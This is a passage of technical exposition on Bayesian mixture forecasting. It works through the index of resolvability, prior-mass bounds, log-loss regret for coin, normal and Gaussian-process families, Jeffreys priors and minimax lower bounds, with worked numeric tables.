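The closed form requires an average over the whole prior, which is often hard to compute. Zhang bounds it using only the prior's weight close to the truth. Write B_ε for the set of models with D(q‖p_θ) ≤ ε. For every ε > 0,

E_π[exp(−(n/λ) D(q‖p_θ))] ≥ exp(−(n/λ) ε) π(B_ε)

because each model in B_ε contributes at least exp(−(n/λ) ε) and the others contribute at least zero. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −λ/n gives

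r(λ, n) ≤ ε − (λ/n) ln π(B_ε)

The first form of the definition gives the same bound if w is the prior restricted to B_ε, the choice used earlier for a continuum of models. Any ε gives a valid bound, and the best ε minimizes the sum of the two terms. For the normal family with the uniform prior, the best ε is 1/(2n), so B_ε contains the means within 1/√n of the true mean. At n = 1,000, that range has prior weight 0.063, and the bound on n × r is 0.5 + 2.76 = 3.26 nats, compared with the exact value of 2.53.

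Zhang also uses a cruder summary, the critical prior-mass radius. It is the smallest ε at which the penalty no longer exceeds ε:

ε* = inf{ε : ε ≥ −(λ/n) ln π(B_ε)}

At ε* both terms of the prior-mass bound are at most ε*, so r(λ, n) ≤ 2ε*.

There is a bound in the other direction too. Take any ε below ε*. By definition the prior weight of B_ε is then less than exp(−(n/λ) ε). Models inside B_ε contribute at most their prior weight to the average in the closed form, and models outside it contribute at most exp(−(n/λ) ε), so the average is below 2 exp(−(n/λ) ε). Hence r is more than ε − (λ/n) ln 2, and letting ε rise to ε* gives

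ε* − (λ/n) ln 2 ≤ r(λ, n) ≤ 2ε*

Once nε*/λ exceeds a few nats, the critical radius and the resolvability are within a factor of about two of each other, so the radius also bounds the resolvability from below, up to that factor. If the prior has too little mass near the truth, no choice of w can make r small.

The table gives totals in nats for the normal family with the uniform prior, λ = 1 and a true mean of 0.3. The last column is the mixture's actual expected regret, the quantity covered by the guarantee below.

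| n | n × r | Prior-mass bound | n × ε* | Mixture's expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.53 | 3.26 | 2.05 | 2.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.69 | 4.41 | 3.01 | 3.19 |
| 100,000 | 4.84 | 5.56 | 4.02 | 4.34 |

### How resolvability changes with the sample size and the prior

Resolvability depends on λ and n only through the ratio λ/n, so doubling λ has the same effect as halving the data. As n grows, the penalty carries less weight, the best w concentrates on models closer to the truth, and r falls. The total n × r rises at a decreasing rate. At λ = 1, this rate is the average divergence under the current best w, which for the normal family is 1/(2n) nats per extra observation.

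The resolvability r falls to zero as n grows if every B_ε with ε > 0 has positive prior weight, because a small enough ε and then a large enough n bring the prior-mass bound below any target. If some B_ε has weight zero, the prior puts all its weight on models with divergence above ε, so r stays above ε for every n. This happens when no model in the family comes close to the truth.

How fast r falls as n grows depends on how quickly the prior weight of B_ε shrinks with ε. In a smooth family with d parameters, the weight is again proportional to ε^(d/2), so r is roughly (λd/2n) ln n. Some priors over richer families, such as sets of functions, put far less weight near any given member. If ln(1/π(B_ε)) grows like ε^(−a) for some a > 0, solving ε = (λ/n) ε^(−a) gives a critical radius of (λ/n)^(1/(1+a)). With a = 1 and λ = 1, the radius at n = 10,000 is 0.01, more than thirty times the radius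 in the table.

A poor prior adds at most a fixed number of nats to the total nr, as long as it leaves enough weight near the truth. Suppose a new prior gives every set of models at least a fraction a of the weight that the old one did. The average in the closed form then falls by at most a factor of a, so r rises by at most (λ/n) ln(1/a). For example, a uniform prior on the means from −500 to 500 has a thousandth of the density of the uniform prior on the unit interval, so it adds at most 6.9 nats to the total at λ = 1, for any n.

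A statistician who cannot decide between ten priors can average them with equal weights. By the same calculation, at λ = 1, the total for the averaged prior is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, above the lowest of the ten individual totals.

### What resolvability guarantees about forecasts

Set λ = 1, so that the minimum of the objective is the mixture's total regret, and let the n observations be independent draws from q. For a fixed w, the expected value of the objective is nE_π[w D(q‖p_θ)] + D(wπ‖π), whose minimum over w is n × r(1, n). The minimum taken separately for each data set is at most the value at any fixed w, so its expectation is at most the minimum of the expectations:

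E[mixture's total regret against q] ≤ n × r(1, n)

Barron and Cover's redundancy bound works the same way, but with a choice among single models instead of weightings. Haussler and Barron prove the prior-mass version directly. They remove from the mixture every model outside a neighbourhood of the truth, which can only lower the probability the mixture gives the data, and then apply Jensen's inequality. They define the neighbourhood using the KL divergence between distributions over whole sequences, so their argument also covers dependent observations.

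The inequality is loose because the posterior adapts to the sample, whereas w is fixed in advance. In the normal example, the table shows a loss of half a nat at every n, because the sample mean fits the data better than the true mean by half a nat on average. For smooth families, Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, quote a precise formula from Clarke and Barron that gives a loss of half a nat per parameter.

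Haussler and Opper also prove a lower bound, which has the same form as n × r but replaces the KL divergence with half the Rényi divergence of order ½. After subtracting a constant γ, the bound holds for every truth outside a set of prior probability at most e^(−γ), so γ = 3 covers at least 95% of the prior probability. In smooth families with d parameters, the two bounds differ by 0.69d + γ nats for large n, so the lower bound also grows with ln n.

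Nothing in the proof requires the prior to behave well away from the truth. Haussler and Opper analyse a family that shows how little it requires even nearby. Each observation is at least some unknown threshold θ, and the excess over the threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. If the true threshold is 0, every model with a higher threshold has infinite KL divergence, because it rules out observations that do occur. A model with a lower threshold has a divergence equal to the distance |θ|. With the prior density ½e^(−|θ|), the closed form gives the upper half of the family no role and yields

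n × r(1, n) = ln(2(n + 1))

This is 7.6 nats at n = 1,000, and the mixture's actual expected regret is about 6.6. Haussler and Opper find growth proportional to ln n for this family. The rate is twice that of a smooth one-parameter family because the divergence here rises in proportion to the distance rather than its square.

#### From the total to a single forecast

Let p̂_t be the mixture's forecast for observation t, made after t − 1 observations. Because the forecasts' losses add up over the sequence, the mixture's expected total regret is the sum of the expected divergences of its n forecasts (the chain rule for KL divergence). Dividing by n gives

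(1/n) Σ_t E[D(q‖p̂_t)] ≤ r(1, n)

The averaged forecast p̄ = (1/n) Σ_t p̂_t also satisfies this bound by convexity, so E[D(q‖p̄)] ≤ r(1, n). For the normal family with the uniform prior and n = 1,000, the expected divergence of p̄ is at most 0.0025 nats. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the probability p̄ gives to any event is within 0.036 of the true one on average.

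The bound applies to the average over rounds, and the last round can be better or worse than that average. In the normal family it is better. After a thousand observations, the expected divergence of the next forecast is 0.0005, a fifth of the bound, because most of the regret comes from the early rounds. Averaging the forecasts keeps those early errors in the predictor, but it gives a guarantee that holds for every prior.

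The forecasts can also get worse before they improve. Suppose the true coin is fair, and the prior gives the fair coin a weight of 0.01 and the 0.3 and 0.7 coins 0.495 each. The first forecast is exactly 0.5, so its divergence is zero. The next tosses favour one of the biased coins by chance, which shifts the mixture towards that coin. The expected divergence is 0.013 nats for the second forecast and 0.042 for the eleventh. The total expected divergence stays below ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but the forecast after ten tosses is worse on average than the first.

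For the final forecast, Zhang proves a weaker result that depends on resolvability alone. For any event chosen before seeing the data, the expected gap between the mixture's latest probability and the true probability is at most (2A + √(2A) + 1/√n)/2, where A = r(1, n) + (ln 2)/n. In the normal example with n = 1,000, this bound is 0.06. The result does not bound the log loss, and it gives little control over individual models, since the posterior can keep much of its weight far from the truth even when r is small.

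### When the truth is drawn from the prior

So far the truth has been fixed, and the bound depends on how much prior weight lies near it. A different question is how the learner does on average if the truth is itself a random draw from the prior. Here the expected total regret has an exact expression:

E_θ[D(p_θⁿ‖mⁿ)] = I(θ; X₁, …, X_n)

On the left, p_θⁿ is the distribution of n observations from model θ, and mⁿ is the mixture's distribution over the same sequences. The right side is the mutual information between the parameter and the data, which is the average number of nats the data provide about the parameter. The identity follows almost directly from the definition of mutual information as the average KL divergence from the distribution of the data given θ to their overall distribution, which is mⁿ when θ is drawn from the prior.

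Haussler and Opper use the identity to show that the mixture is the best forecaster on average, because any other forecaster's average total regret is larger by exactly the KL divergence from mⁿ to the distribution that forecaster assigns to sequences. They also cite a general theorem linking this average case to the worst case. The smallest worst-case expected regret any forecaster can achieve over a family equals the largest mutual information any prior on the family can produce.

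For a normal mean with a standard normal prior, the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + n), or 3.45 nats at n = 1,000. Averaging n × r over truths drawn from the same prior gives 3.95, again about half a nat more. However, n × r varies widely between truths. If the true mean is 10, ten standard deviations from the centre of the prior, n × r is 53 nats. The average-case result gives no guarantee to a learner whose prior is badly wrong, while the bound for a fixed truth shows how much the error can add to the regret.

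Mutual information can be easier to bound than resolvability when many models make identical forecasts. In Haussler and Barron's example of noisy yes-or-no labels, two functions that agree on all n inputs give the labels the same distribution, so the mutual information is at most the logarithm of the number of distinct labellings the functions can produce. If the class has VC dimension d, meaning that the largest set of inputs its functions can label in every possible way has size d, the number of labellings is at most (en/d)^d for n ≥ d. The average regret is therefore at most d ln(en/d) for any prior. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound is 56 nats, even if the class contains infinitely many functions.

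The average-case view also gives a bound for the last round. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, show that the smallest achievable expected loss on a new observation never rises as the sample grows, because an optimal forecaster can always ignore the extra data. The expected loss of a forecaster who knew θ stays constant, so the mixture's expected excess loss never rises either, and in round n it is at most the average over the n rounds, I(θ; X₁, …, X_n)/n. The coin prior that made the forecasts worse does not contradict this, because it gives the fair coin a probability of only 1/100. When the true coin is one of the two biased ones, the first forecast of 0.5 is poor and later tosses improve it on average.

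## A coin of unknown bias

Coins with any bias θ from 0 to 1 form the simplest family with a continuum of models, and every quantity defined so far has an exact formula for this family. In this example, the true coin is fair, the prior over θ is uniform, and λ = 1.

### Three totals for a fair coin

The uniform prior leads to a simple forecasting rule. After S heads in i tosses, the learner gives heads a probability of (S + 1)/(i + 2) on the next toss, a special case of a formula that Duchi derives in lecture notes for a Stanford statistics course. Multiplying the successive forecasts gives any particular sequence with k heads in n tosses the probability

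1/((n + 1) C(n, k))

where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k heads can fall. Under this mixture every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely, and so is every order for a given number of heads. The ten tosses with seven heads therefore have probability 1/(11 × 120), a loss of 7.19 nats. The fair coin loses 6.93 on the same tosses and the three-coin learner 6.82.

Averaging over all the sequences a fair coin can produce gives the mixture's expected total regret:

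ln(n + 1) − H_n

Here H_n is the entropy of the number of heads, or its expected negative log-probability. At n = 1,000 the regret is 6.91 − 4.18 = 2.73 nats.

For the resolvability, the KL divergence of model θ from the fair coin is −½ ln(4θ(1−θ)), so the average in the closed form is

∫₀¹ (4θ(1−θ))^(n/2) dθ = 2ⁿ B(n/2 + 1, n/2 + 1)

where B is the Beta function. Minus the logarithm of this number is n × r, or 3.23 nats at n = 1,000.

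The prior-mass bound needs the weight of the models within ε of the truth. The divergence is at most ε when θ lies within ½√(1 − e^(−2ε)) of one half, and under a uniform prior the weight of that interval is its length:

π(B_ε) = √(1 − e^(−2ε))

The bound on the total is smallest at ε = ½ ln(1 + 1/n), where it equals (n/2) ln(1 + 1/n) + ½ ln(n + 1).

| n | Mixture's expected regret | n × r | Prior-mass bound |
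|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.59 | 2.08 | 2.81 |
| 1,000 | 2.73 | 3.23 | 3.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.88 | 4.38 | 5.11 |

All three totals rise by about 1.15 nats (½ ln 10) with each tenfold increase in n, so the gaps between them hardly change.

The resolvability total exceeds the true regret by half a nat. For even n, n × r is exactly the mixture's regret on a run with as many heads as tails, because every model's regret equals its expected value there. Any other run has a smaller C(n, k), which lowers the regret by about 2(k − n/2)²/n nats when k is near n/2. The variance of the number of heads is n/4, so the average reduction is ½ nat.

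The prior-mass bound is larger again, by about 0.73 nats, because it discards part of the average in the closed form. At n = 1,000 that average is 0.0396. Coins in the best interval, from 0.484 to 0.516, contribute 0.0270, about two thirds of the total. The bound uses only 0.0192, because it drops the coins outside the interval and treats every coin inside as if it were as far from the truth as the endpoints. The gap of 0.73 nats is the logarithm of 0.0396/0.0192.

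### From one coin to d parameters

Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, found the general form of this regret. For a smooth family with d parameters, the mixture's expected total regret approaches

(d/2) ln(n/(2πe)) + ½ ln det I(θ₀) + ln(1/π(θ₀))

as n grows. The law applies when the true parameter θ₀ lies in the interior of the parameter range and the prior density π(θ₀) is positive and continuous there. (In 2πe, and wherever π has no argument in the rest of this section, it is the number 3.14159.) The matrix I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the KL divergence rises as the parameters move away from θ₀. For a coin it is the single number 1/(θ₀(1−θ₀)), which equals 4 for a fair coin and 101 for a coin that lands heads once in a hundred tosses. With a uniform prior and a fair coin, the formula gives 2.73 nats at n = 1,000,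 the same as the exact calculation.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, explain the terms using the prior weight of the models near the truth, as in the earlier estimate for smooth families. Those models fill a cube with sides of about 1/√n, so their weight is about π(θ₀)n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of that weight is (d/2) ln n + ln(1/π(θ₀)). If the Fisher information is large, small changes in the parameters make the fit much worse, so the region of good models is smaller by a factor of √det I(θ₀).

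The constant inside the first logarithm comes from doing this calculation more carefully. Near the truth, exp(−nD) is a bell curve in the parameters, and integrating it replaces n with n/(2π), which gives the limit of n × r. The further factor of e in the exact regret lowers the total by half a nat per parameter, as in the coin table. Lattimore and Hutter's bound has n/(2π), so it matches n × r rather than the exact regret, but it also covers data that are neither independent nor identically distributed.

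A six-sided die has five free parameters. With a prior described below, a learner's total regret after a thousand rolls is about 12.9 nats, compared with 3.2 for a coin with the corresponding prior. Rolling the die ten times as often would add 5.8 nats. Letting the coin's chance of heads depend on the previous toss adds a second unknown parameter, so regret grows like ln n instead of ½ ln n. For a Markov chain with N states, Lattimore and Hutter obtain N(N−1)/2 times ln n.

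No other forecasting method avoids the (d/2) ln n regret for most parameter values. Barron and Hengartner (1998), in *Information theory and superefficiency*, use a theorem by Rissanen, which shows that any code, and so any forecaster, has a total regret of at least that order except on a set of parameter values with zero volume. A forecaster can do better on a few special coins, for instance by assuming from the start that the coin is fair.

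### The Jeffreys prior

The constant in the law depends on the coin's true bias, so a prior that works well for one coin may work badly for another. For the uniform prior, the exact regret for a coin of bias θ₀ is again ln(n + 1) minus the entropy of the number of heads. If the coin rarely lands heads, that number varies less, so its entropy is smaller and the regret is larger.

The prior that removes this dependence is the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to √det I(θ). Where the information is high and the region of good models is small, the density is higher by the same factor. As Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, put it, this prior gives small KL balls equal probability. For a coin it is

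1/(π√(θ(1−θ)))

which is 0.64 at θ = ½ and rises without limit towards 0 and 1. The resulting forecast for heads is (S + ½)/(i + 1). The table gives the expected total regret in nats after 1,000 tosses.

| True bias | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 6.9 | 4.0 |

Compared with the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior gives a regret half a nat higher on the fair coin and more than a nat lower on the coin of bias 0.01. The last row does not follow the pattern because a coin that never lands heads is on the boundary of the family, where the law does not apply. There the KL divergence rises in proportion to θ, as in Haussler and Opper's threshold family, and the regret under the uniform prior is ln(n + 1).

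Duchi shows that if the coin's bias is drawn from a prior and the learner uses that same prior, the learner's average regret is the Jeffreys value minus the KL divergence of the prior from the Jeffreys prior. For the uniform prior that divergence is 0.14 nats, so the average regret is 3.03 instead of 3.18. For large n, the average regret is therefore largest when the bias is drawn from the Jeffreys prior.

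Jeffreys had a different motive. He wanted inferences that don't depend on how the statistician labels the models. A uniform prior depends on the labels. For example, spreading the weight evenly over θ² instead of θ gives the coin of bias 0.1 a density of 0.2 in terms of θ, rather than 1, which raises the regret there by ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Balasubramanian, in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, argues that the Jeffreys prior treats all distributions, rather than all parameter values, as equally likely. He defines the "razor" of a model family as the average of exp(−nD) under this prior, the same average that appears in the resolvability at λ = 1. A family scores well if many of its members are close to the truth, so a family with one excellent model and many poor ones can score worse than a family of fairly good models.

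The recipe fails when the density has an infinite integral. Duchi's example is the family of exponential distributions with an unknown rate θ, where the Fisher information is 1/θ² and the Jeffreys density would be proportional to 1/θ over all positive numbers. If the prior density is e^(−θ) instead, the constant added to ½ ln(n/(2πe)) is θ₀ + ln(1/θ₀), where θ₀ is the true rate. The constant is 1 nat when θ₀ = 1 and 7.7 nats when θ₀ = 10.

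### Mixtures that reach the best worst case

A forecaster may want a guarantee for every sequence, with regret against the model that fits best in hindsight. The smallest possible worst case is then larger by half a nat per parameter, because the best model in hindsight fits better than the truth. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, ask whether a Bayes mixture can attain this value, including its constant. The value is

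(d/2) ln(n/(2π)) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ

For a coin the integral is π, and at n = 1,000 the smallest worst case is about 3.7 nats.

The plain Jeffreys mixture attains the asymptotic minimax regret on sequences with a reasonable share of both heads and tails. On a thousand tails in a row, however, its regret is 4.0 nats, and the excess of about a third of a nat does not shrink as n grows. Putting extra prior weight near biases of 0 and 1 corrects this. Xie and Barron did so in earlier work for coins, dice and similar sources, and Takeuchi and Barron give a more exact correction for one-parameter exponential families, which include coins and normal distributions with unknown mean.

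The minimax regret is harder to attain outside the exponential families. The mixture's regret on a sequence depends on how sharply the log loss curves around the best-fitting model for that sequence. In an exponential family this curvature always equals the Fisher information at the best fit. In other families, such as blends of two distributions, some sequences have a different curvature, and no prior restricted to the family attains the best constant term in the regret. Takeuchi and Barron put a small part of the prior on distributions outside the family that fit those sequences better. These distributions add almost no regret on ordinary data, and the modified mixture reaches the minimax regret for sequences whose best fit lies away from the edge of the parameter space.

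Mixtures over models outside the target class also appear in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026), which treats forecasts that depend on an unlimited past through a long list of coefficients. Its prior makes the coefficients independent normal variables, and the proof uses the variational bound of Kakade and Ng and Zhang. The resulting regret is at most

½ Σ_j ln(1 + e s_j/4)

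where s_j is the amount of data bearing on coefficient j multiplied by that coefficient's prior variance. A coefficient with a large s_j adds about half a logarithm, as a parameter does in the Clarke–Barron law. One with s_j far below 1 adds almost nothing, so the total can stay small although the number of coefficients keeps growing with the data.

### Average regret and the next forecast

For a one-parameter family, the average regret over n forecasts is about (ln n)/(2n). The next forecast has a smaller expected KL divergence, about 1/(2n).

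For the fair coin, the forecast after t tosses is close to the observed frequency of heads, whose variance is 1/(4t). Near one half, the KL divergence is about twice the squared error in the forecast, so its expected value is about 1/(2t). Summing over t from 1 to n gives a total that grows like ½ ln n. Barron and colleagues use the same sum to derive the (d/2) ln n law from the accuracy of individual forecasts.

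The learner loses 2.73 nats over a thousand tosses, 1.59 of them in the first hundred. The average loss per toss is about 5 times the expected divergence of the next forecast, as it was for the normal family. This ratio grows to about 12 after a million tosses.

Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, call predicting the whole sequence online learning and predicting the next outcome batch learning. The extra logarithm in the online problem can also appear in bounds on the posterior. Zhang notes that in parametric families the simplest form of his inequality gives a rate of (ln n)/n when the correct rate is 1/n, and he needs a more complicated version to remove the logarithm. In richer, nonparametric families the simplest form gives the correct rate.

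Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically Minimax Bayes Predictive Densities*, expands the expected divergence of the next forecast in powers of 1/n. The leading term is d/(2n) for every smooth positive prior, and the prior first appears in the 1/n² term. Since the sum of 1/t² over all t is finite, the prior's effect on the total divergence is a constant, which agrees with the Clarke–Barron law. The best prior for the next forecast can also differ from the best prior for the total. For families in which the parameters only shift the distribution, Aslan finds that the uniform prior, which is the Jeffreys prior there, has the smallest worst-case risk for the next forecast, but in three or more dimensions another prior has a lower risk whatever the true parameter is.

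### What a poor prior costs

In the Clarke–Barron law, the prior appears only in the term ln(1/π(θ₀)). A prior whose density at the truth is 100 times smaller adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the total, and this amount does not grow with the number of flips.

Suppose the learner is nearly sure that the coin favours heads, and spreads 99% of the prior weight evenly over biases between 0.8 and 1. The remaining 1% is uniform over the whole range, so the density at ½ is 0.01. The first forecast for heads is 0.90, which has an expected divergence of 0.49 nats if the coin is fair. Each fair toss then gives, on average, at least 0.22 nats of evidence against every bias in the favoured range, so about twenty tosses offset the prior odds of roughly 100 to 1. After a thousand tosses the total regret is 7.3 nats, compared with 2.7 for a learner with a uniform prior. After a million it is 10.8, compared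 with 6.2. By then the extra regret per toss is negligible, and the two learners' next forecasts are nearly identical.

The extra regret from a prior density that is too small at the truth does not depend on n, but it can grow with the number of parameters. If a model has ten parameters with independent priors, and each prior density is 100 times too small at the truth, the extra regret is 10 ln 100 ≈ 46 nats. With many parameters and little data, this can exceed the logarithmic term.

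A density of zero at the truth does not prevent learning if there is enough weight nearby. Take the prior density 4|θ − ½|, which vanishes at the fair coin and rises in straight lines on both sides. The integral in the closed form is then easy, and

n × r = ln(n/2 + 1)

This is 6.2 nats at n = 1,000, compared with 3.2 for the uniform prior. The prior weight within ε of the truth is proportional to ε instead of √ε, so total regret grows like ln n instead of ½ ln n. The average regret per toss still falls to zero, but the extra total regret from using this prior instead of the uniform one grows with n.

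When the truth lies outside the prior's support, the regret grows in proportion to n. If the coin is fair and the prior is uniform on biases from 0.6 to 1, the closest model in the support has bias 0.6, at a KL divergence of 0.0204 nats from the fair coin. Data cannot give weight to biases outside the support, so the posterior concentrates at 0.6 and the learner keeps forecasting heads with a probability of about 0.6. The expected total regret is about 26 nats after a thousand tosses and 212 after ten thousand. The learner who gave the fair coin a density of 0.01 has a regret of about 8.5 nats after ten thousand tosses.

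## Smooth functions and Gaussian process priors

A coin is described by one unknown number, but a curve, such as the temperature over a day, needs infinitely many. The (d/2) ln n law gives no finite answer when d is infinite. Resolvability still gives one if the prior puts most of its probability on curves whose fine details are small.

### A curve as a list of coefficients

Write the curve on the unit interval as a constant plus sine and cosine waves of rising frequency, each scaled to have a mean square of 1. Learning the curve then means learning an infinite list of coefficients. In the Gaussian sequence model, each observation is a noisy recording of the whole curve, which gives every coefficient plus independent normal noise of variance 1. If the truth has coefficients f₁, f₂, … and a model has θ₁, θ₂, …, then

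D(q‖p_θ) = ½ Σ_k (θ_k − f_k)²

which is half the average squared gap between the two curves. In ordinary regression, the learner sees the curve at one random point per observation, again with noise of variance 1. If the points are uniform, the divergence is the same, so n × r is the same too, although the mixture's actual regret can differ.

The true function has smoothness β if its coefficients f_k satisfy Σ_k k^(2β) f_k² ≤ 1. A larger β forces the high-frequency coefficients to shrink faster. For β = 1, the condition limits the function's root-mean-square slope to about 3.14.

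The prior makes the coefficients independent normal variables with mean zero and variances v_k = k^(−1−2α). This is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Its draws have smoothness just below α. If α = β, the sum Σ_k k^(2β) θ_k² is infinite with probability 1, so the prior assigns probability zero to the smoothness class that contains the truth. Castillo (2008), in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors*, cites an earlier observation that the posterior does too. The prior-mass bound still applies to the learner, because it requires only that the prior put weight near the truth.

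### Prior mass near a smooth curve

Let δ be the distance between two coefficient lists, so that D = δ²/2. The prior-mass bound depends on the probability that a draw from the prior lands within δ of the truth. Van der Vaart and van Zanten split the negative logarithm of this probability into two terms in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (2008).

The first is the cost of approximating the truth by a curve that the prior can easily reach. A ball around a curve h has at least exp(−½ Σ_k h_k²/v_k) times the prior weight of an equal ball around zero. Take h to be the truth with every coefficient after the K-th set to zero. The smoothness condition keeps the squared error of h below K^(−2β), so K of order δ^(−1/β) brings h within δ/2 of the truth. If α = β, the cost is

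½ Σ_{k≤K} k^(1+2β) f_k² ≤ K/2

The second term comes from the small-ball probability, the chance that a prior draw lies within δ/2 of zero. The coefficients after the J-th have a combined variance of order J^(−2α), which is small enough when J is of order δ^(−1/α). For k ≤ J, the k-th coefficient must be about δ/√J or smaller, but its prior standard deviation is larger than that by a factor of roughly (J/k)^(α+½). The logarithms of these factors add up to a multiple of J, so minus the logarithm of the small-ball probability is of order δ^(−1/α), the order that Castillo quotes from the probability literature.

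With α = β, both costs are of order δ^(−1/β). The bound on n × r is smallest, up to constants, where they match the fit term:

nδ² = δ^(−1/β), so δ² = n^(−2β/(2β+1))

The resolvability r falls like n^(-2β/(2β+1)), so the total n × r grows like n^(1/(2β+1)). For a very smooth curve (large β), the total grows almost as slowly as the logarithmic total of a finite-dimensional family, and for a rough one (β near 0), it is nearly proportional to n.

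Van der Vaart and van Zanten show that the posterior also concentrates within a multiple of δ of the truth in density estimation, regression and classification. Their proof uses both prior mass near the truth and the fact that a Gaussian prior puts all but an exponentially small part of its mass on a set that a limited number of small balls can cover.

### Ten thousand observations of a curve with β = 1

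For this family the closed form of the resolvability, at λ = 1, is

n × r = ½ Σ_k ln(1 + n v_k) + ½ Σ_k n f_k²/(1 + n v_k)

The first sum accounts for having to learn the coefficients and does not depend on the true function. The second is large when the true function has coefficients that are improbable under the prior.

With α = β = 1 and n = 10,000, the first sum is 35.4 nats. The second is at most 5.7, which it reaches if the 17th coefficient is 1/17 and all the others are zero. The total is 41.1 nats, or 0.0041 per observation. The mixture's actual expected regret on this truth is 28.3 nats in the sequence model. The total exceeds it by 12.8 nats, which is half of Σ_k n v_k/(1 + n v_k) = 25.6. This sum acts as an effective number of parameters, so the excess is again half a nat per parameter.

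Yano and Komaki (2016), in *Asymptotically Minimax Prediction in Infinite Sequence Models*, give the exact expected divergence of a Bayesian forecast in this model. For the same truth, their formula gives an expected divergence of 0.0010 nats for the next forecast after 10,000 observations, compared with an average of 0.0028 over the rounds so far. The ratio of the average to the next divergence stays near 2β + 1 = 3 because the total grows as a power of n, whereas for the coin it grew like ln n. A bound on average regret therefore gives the right rate for the next forecast in problems of this kind.

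### Priors that are too rough or too smooth

The learner rarely knows the smoothness β. The table fixes the true function's smoothness at β = 1 and varies the prior. For each prior, it gives the value in nats for the function in the class that is worst for that prior.

| Prior | Learning the coefficients, n = 10,000 | Mismatch with the truth, n = 10,000 | n × r, n = 10,000 | n × r, n = 1,000,000 |
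|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = ½ (too rough) | 153.9 | 0.5 | 154.4 | 1,567 |
| α = 1 (matched) | 35.4 | 5.7 | 41.1 | 203 |
| α = 2 (too smooth) | 12.3 | 64.0 | 76.2 | 1,052 |

The rough prior effectively fits about 157 coefficients, compared with 26 for the matched prior. These coefficients add to the regret even if the true curve is zero everywhere. Van der Vaart and van Zanten found the same effect for Brownian motion, whose paths have smoothness ½. With that prior on the log density, the squared error falls as n^(−1/2) whenever the true log density has smoothness ½ or more, so extra smoothness does not speed up learning.

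The smooth prior, by contrast, can shrink coefficients too much. The true function on which it does worst has a seventh coefficient of 1/7, more than 18 prior standard deviations from zero. After 10,000 observations, the posterior mean for that coefficient still averages only about 0.053, compared with the true value of 0.143.

In general the squared distance between posterior draws and the truth is of order n^(−2 min(α, β)/(2α+1)), and Castillo proves that the posterior contracts no faster. If a small ball around the truth has far less prior weight than the wider neighbourhood of models that fit the data about as well, its posterior weight tends to zero. The posterior then concentrates on a ring around the truth. This holds for every truth in the class when the prior is at least as rough as the truth, and the ring's inner and outer radii differ by a constant factor. For a prior that is too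 smooth, Castillo constructs a truth for which the same result holds up to a logarithmic factor.

A prior over smoothness levels fixes the mismatch. Giving the three priors in the table equal weight adds at most ln 3 to the total for the best of them, by the earlier result on averaging priors. The total is then at most 42.2 nats at n = 10,000 and 204 nats at n = 1,000,000, and the learner doesn't need to know β. To cover other values, the learner can use a grid of α with spacing 1/ln n. Using the grid value just below β instead of β itself changes the total by at most a constant factor. At n = 10,000, a grid from 0 to 10 has about 92 values, which adds 4.5 nats.

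The averaging argument covers only total regret. For the posterior's distance from the truth, Castillo cites a separate result that, under some conditions, a prior on α attains the best rate when β is unknown. Yano and Komaki adapt to unknown smoothness differently. They divide the coefficients into blocks and give each block of size d a prior density proportional to its Euclidean norm to the power 2 − d, which pulls whole blocks towards zero. As the noise shrinks, the ratio of the resulting forecast's worst-case divergence to the smallest possible value tends to 1, with the same prior for every smoothness level.

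### Why no forecaster can beat the rate

No method, Bayesian or not, can improve on the rate n^(−2β/(2β+1)) in the worst case over the smoothness class. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-theoretic determination of minimax rates of convergence*, prove this by reducing estimation to identifying which of N curves generated the data. The curves form the largest set in the class whose members are all more than δ apart, and for smoothness β, ln N is of order δ^(−1/β). An estimate within δ/2 of the truth would identify the curve that generated the data.

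Fano's inequality limits how well anyone can do this. If the curve is a uniform draw from the N candidates, the probability of naming the wrong one is at least

1 − (I + ln 2)/ln N

where I is the mutual information between the curve and the n observations. Yang and Barron bound I by the regret of a Bayes mixture over a finite grid of curves, using the prior-mass bound. If every curve in the class has a grid member within KL divergence ε², and V is the logarithm of the grid's size, then I ≤ V + nε². Both V and ln N grow as the distance to the power −1/β. At a separation δ of the same order as the best ε, ln N is therefore at least 2(I + ln 2), and the guess is wrong at least half the time. The upper and lower bounds come from the same balance between fit and complexity, so they agree up to a constant.

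A small example gives a lower bound on the total regret. Suppose each of the first 20 coefficients is +0.0187 or −0.0187 at random and the rest are zero. All of the roughly one million resulting curves satisfy the condition for β = 1. Ten thousand observations carry 0.61 nats of information about each sign, or 12.2 nats in total. No forecaster's regret, averaged over these curves, can be below this mutual information, so every forecaster has an expected regret of at least 12.2 nats on some curve in the class. The matched prior's 28.3 nats is within a factor of 2.4 of this bound.

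These are worst-case statements. The prior with α = 2 has an expected regret of 9.1 nats if the true curve is zero everywhere, compared with 73 nats for the true curve on which it does worst.

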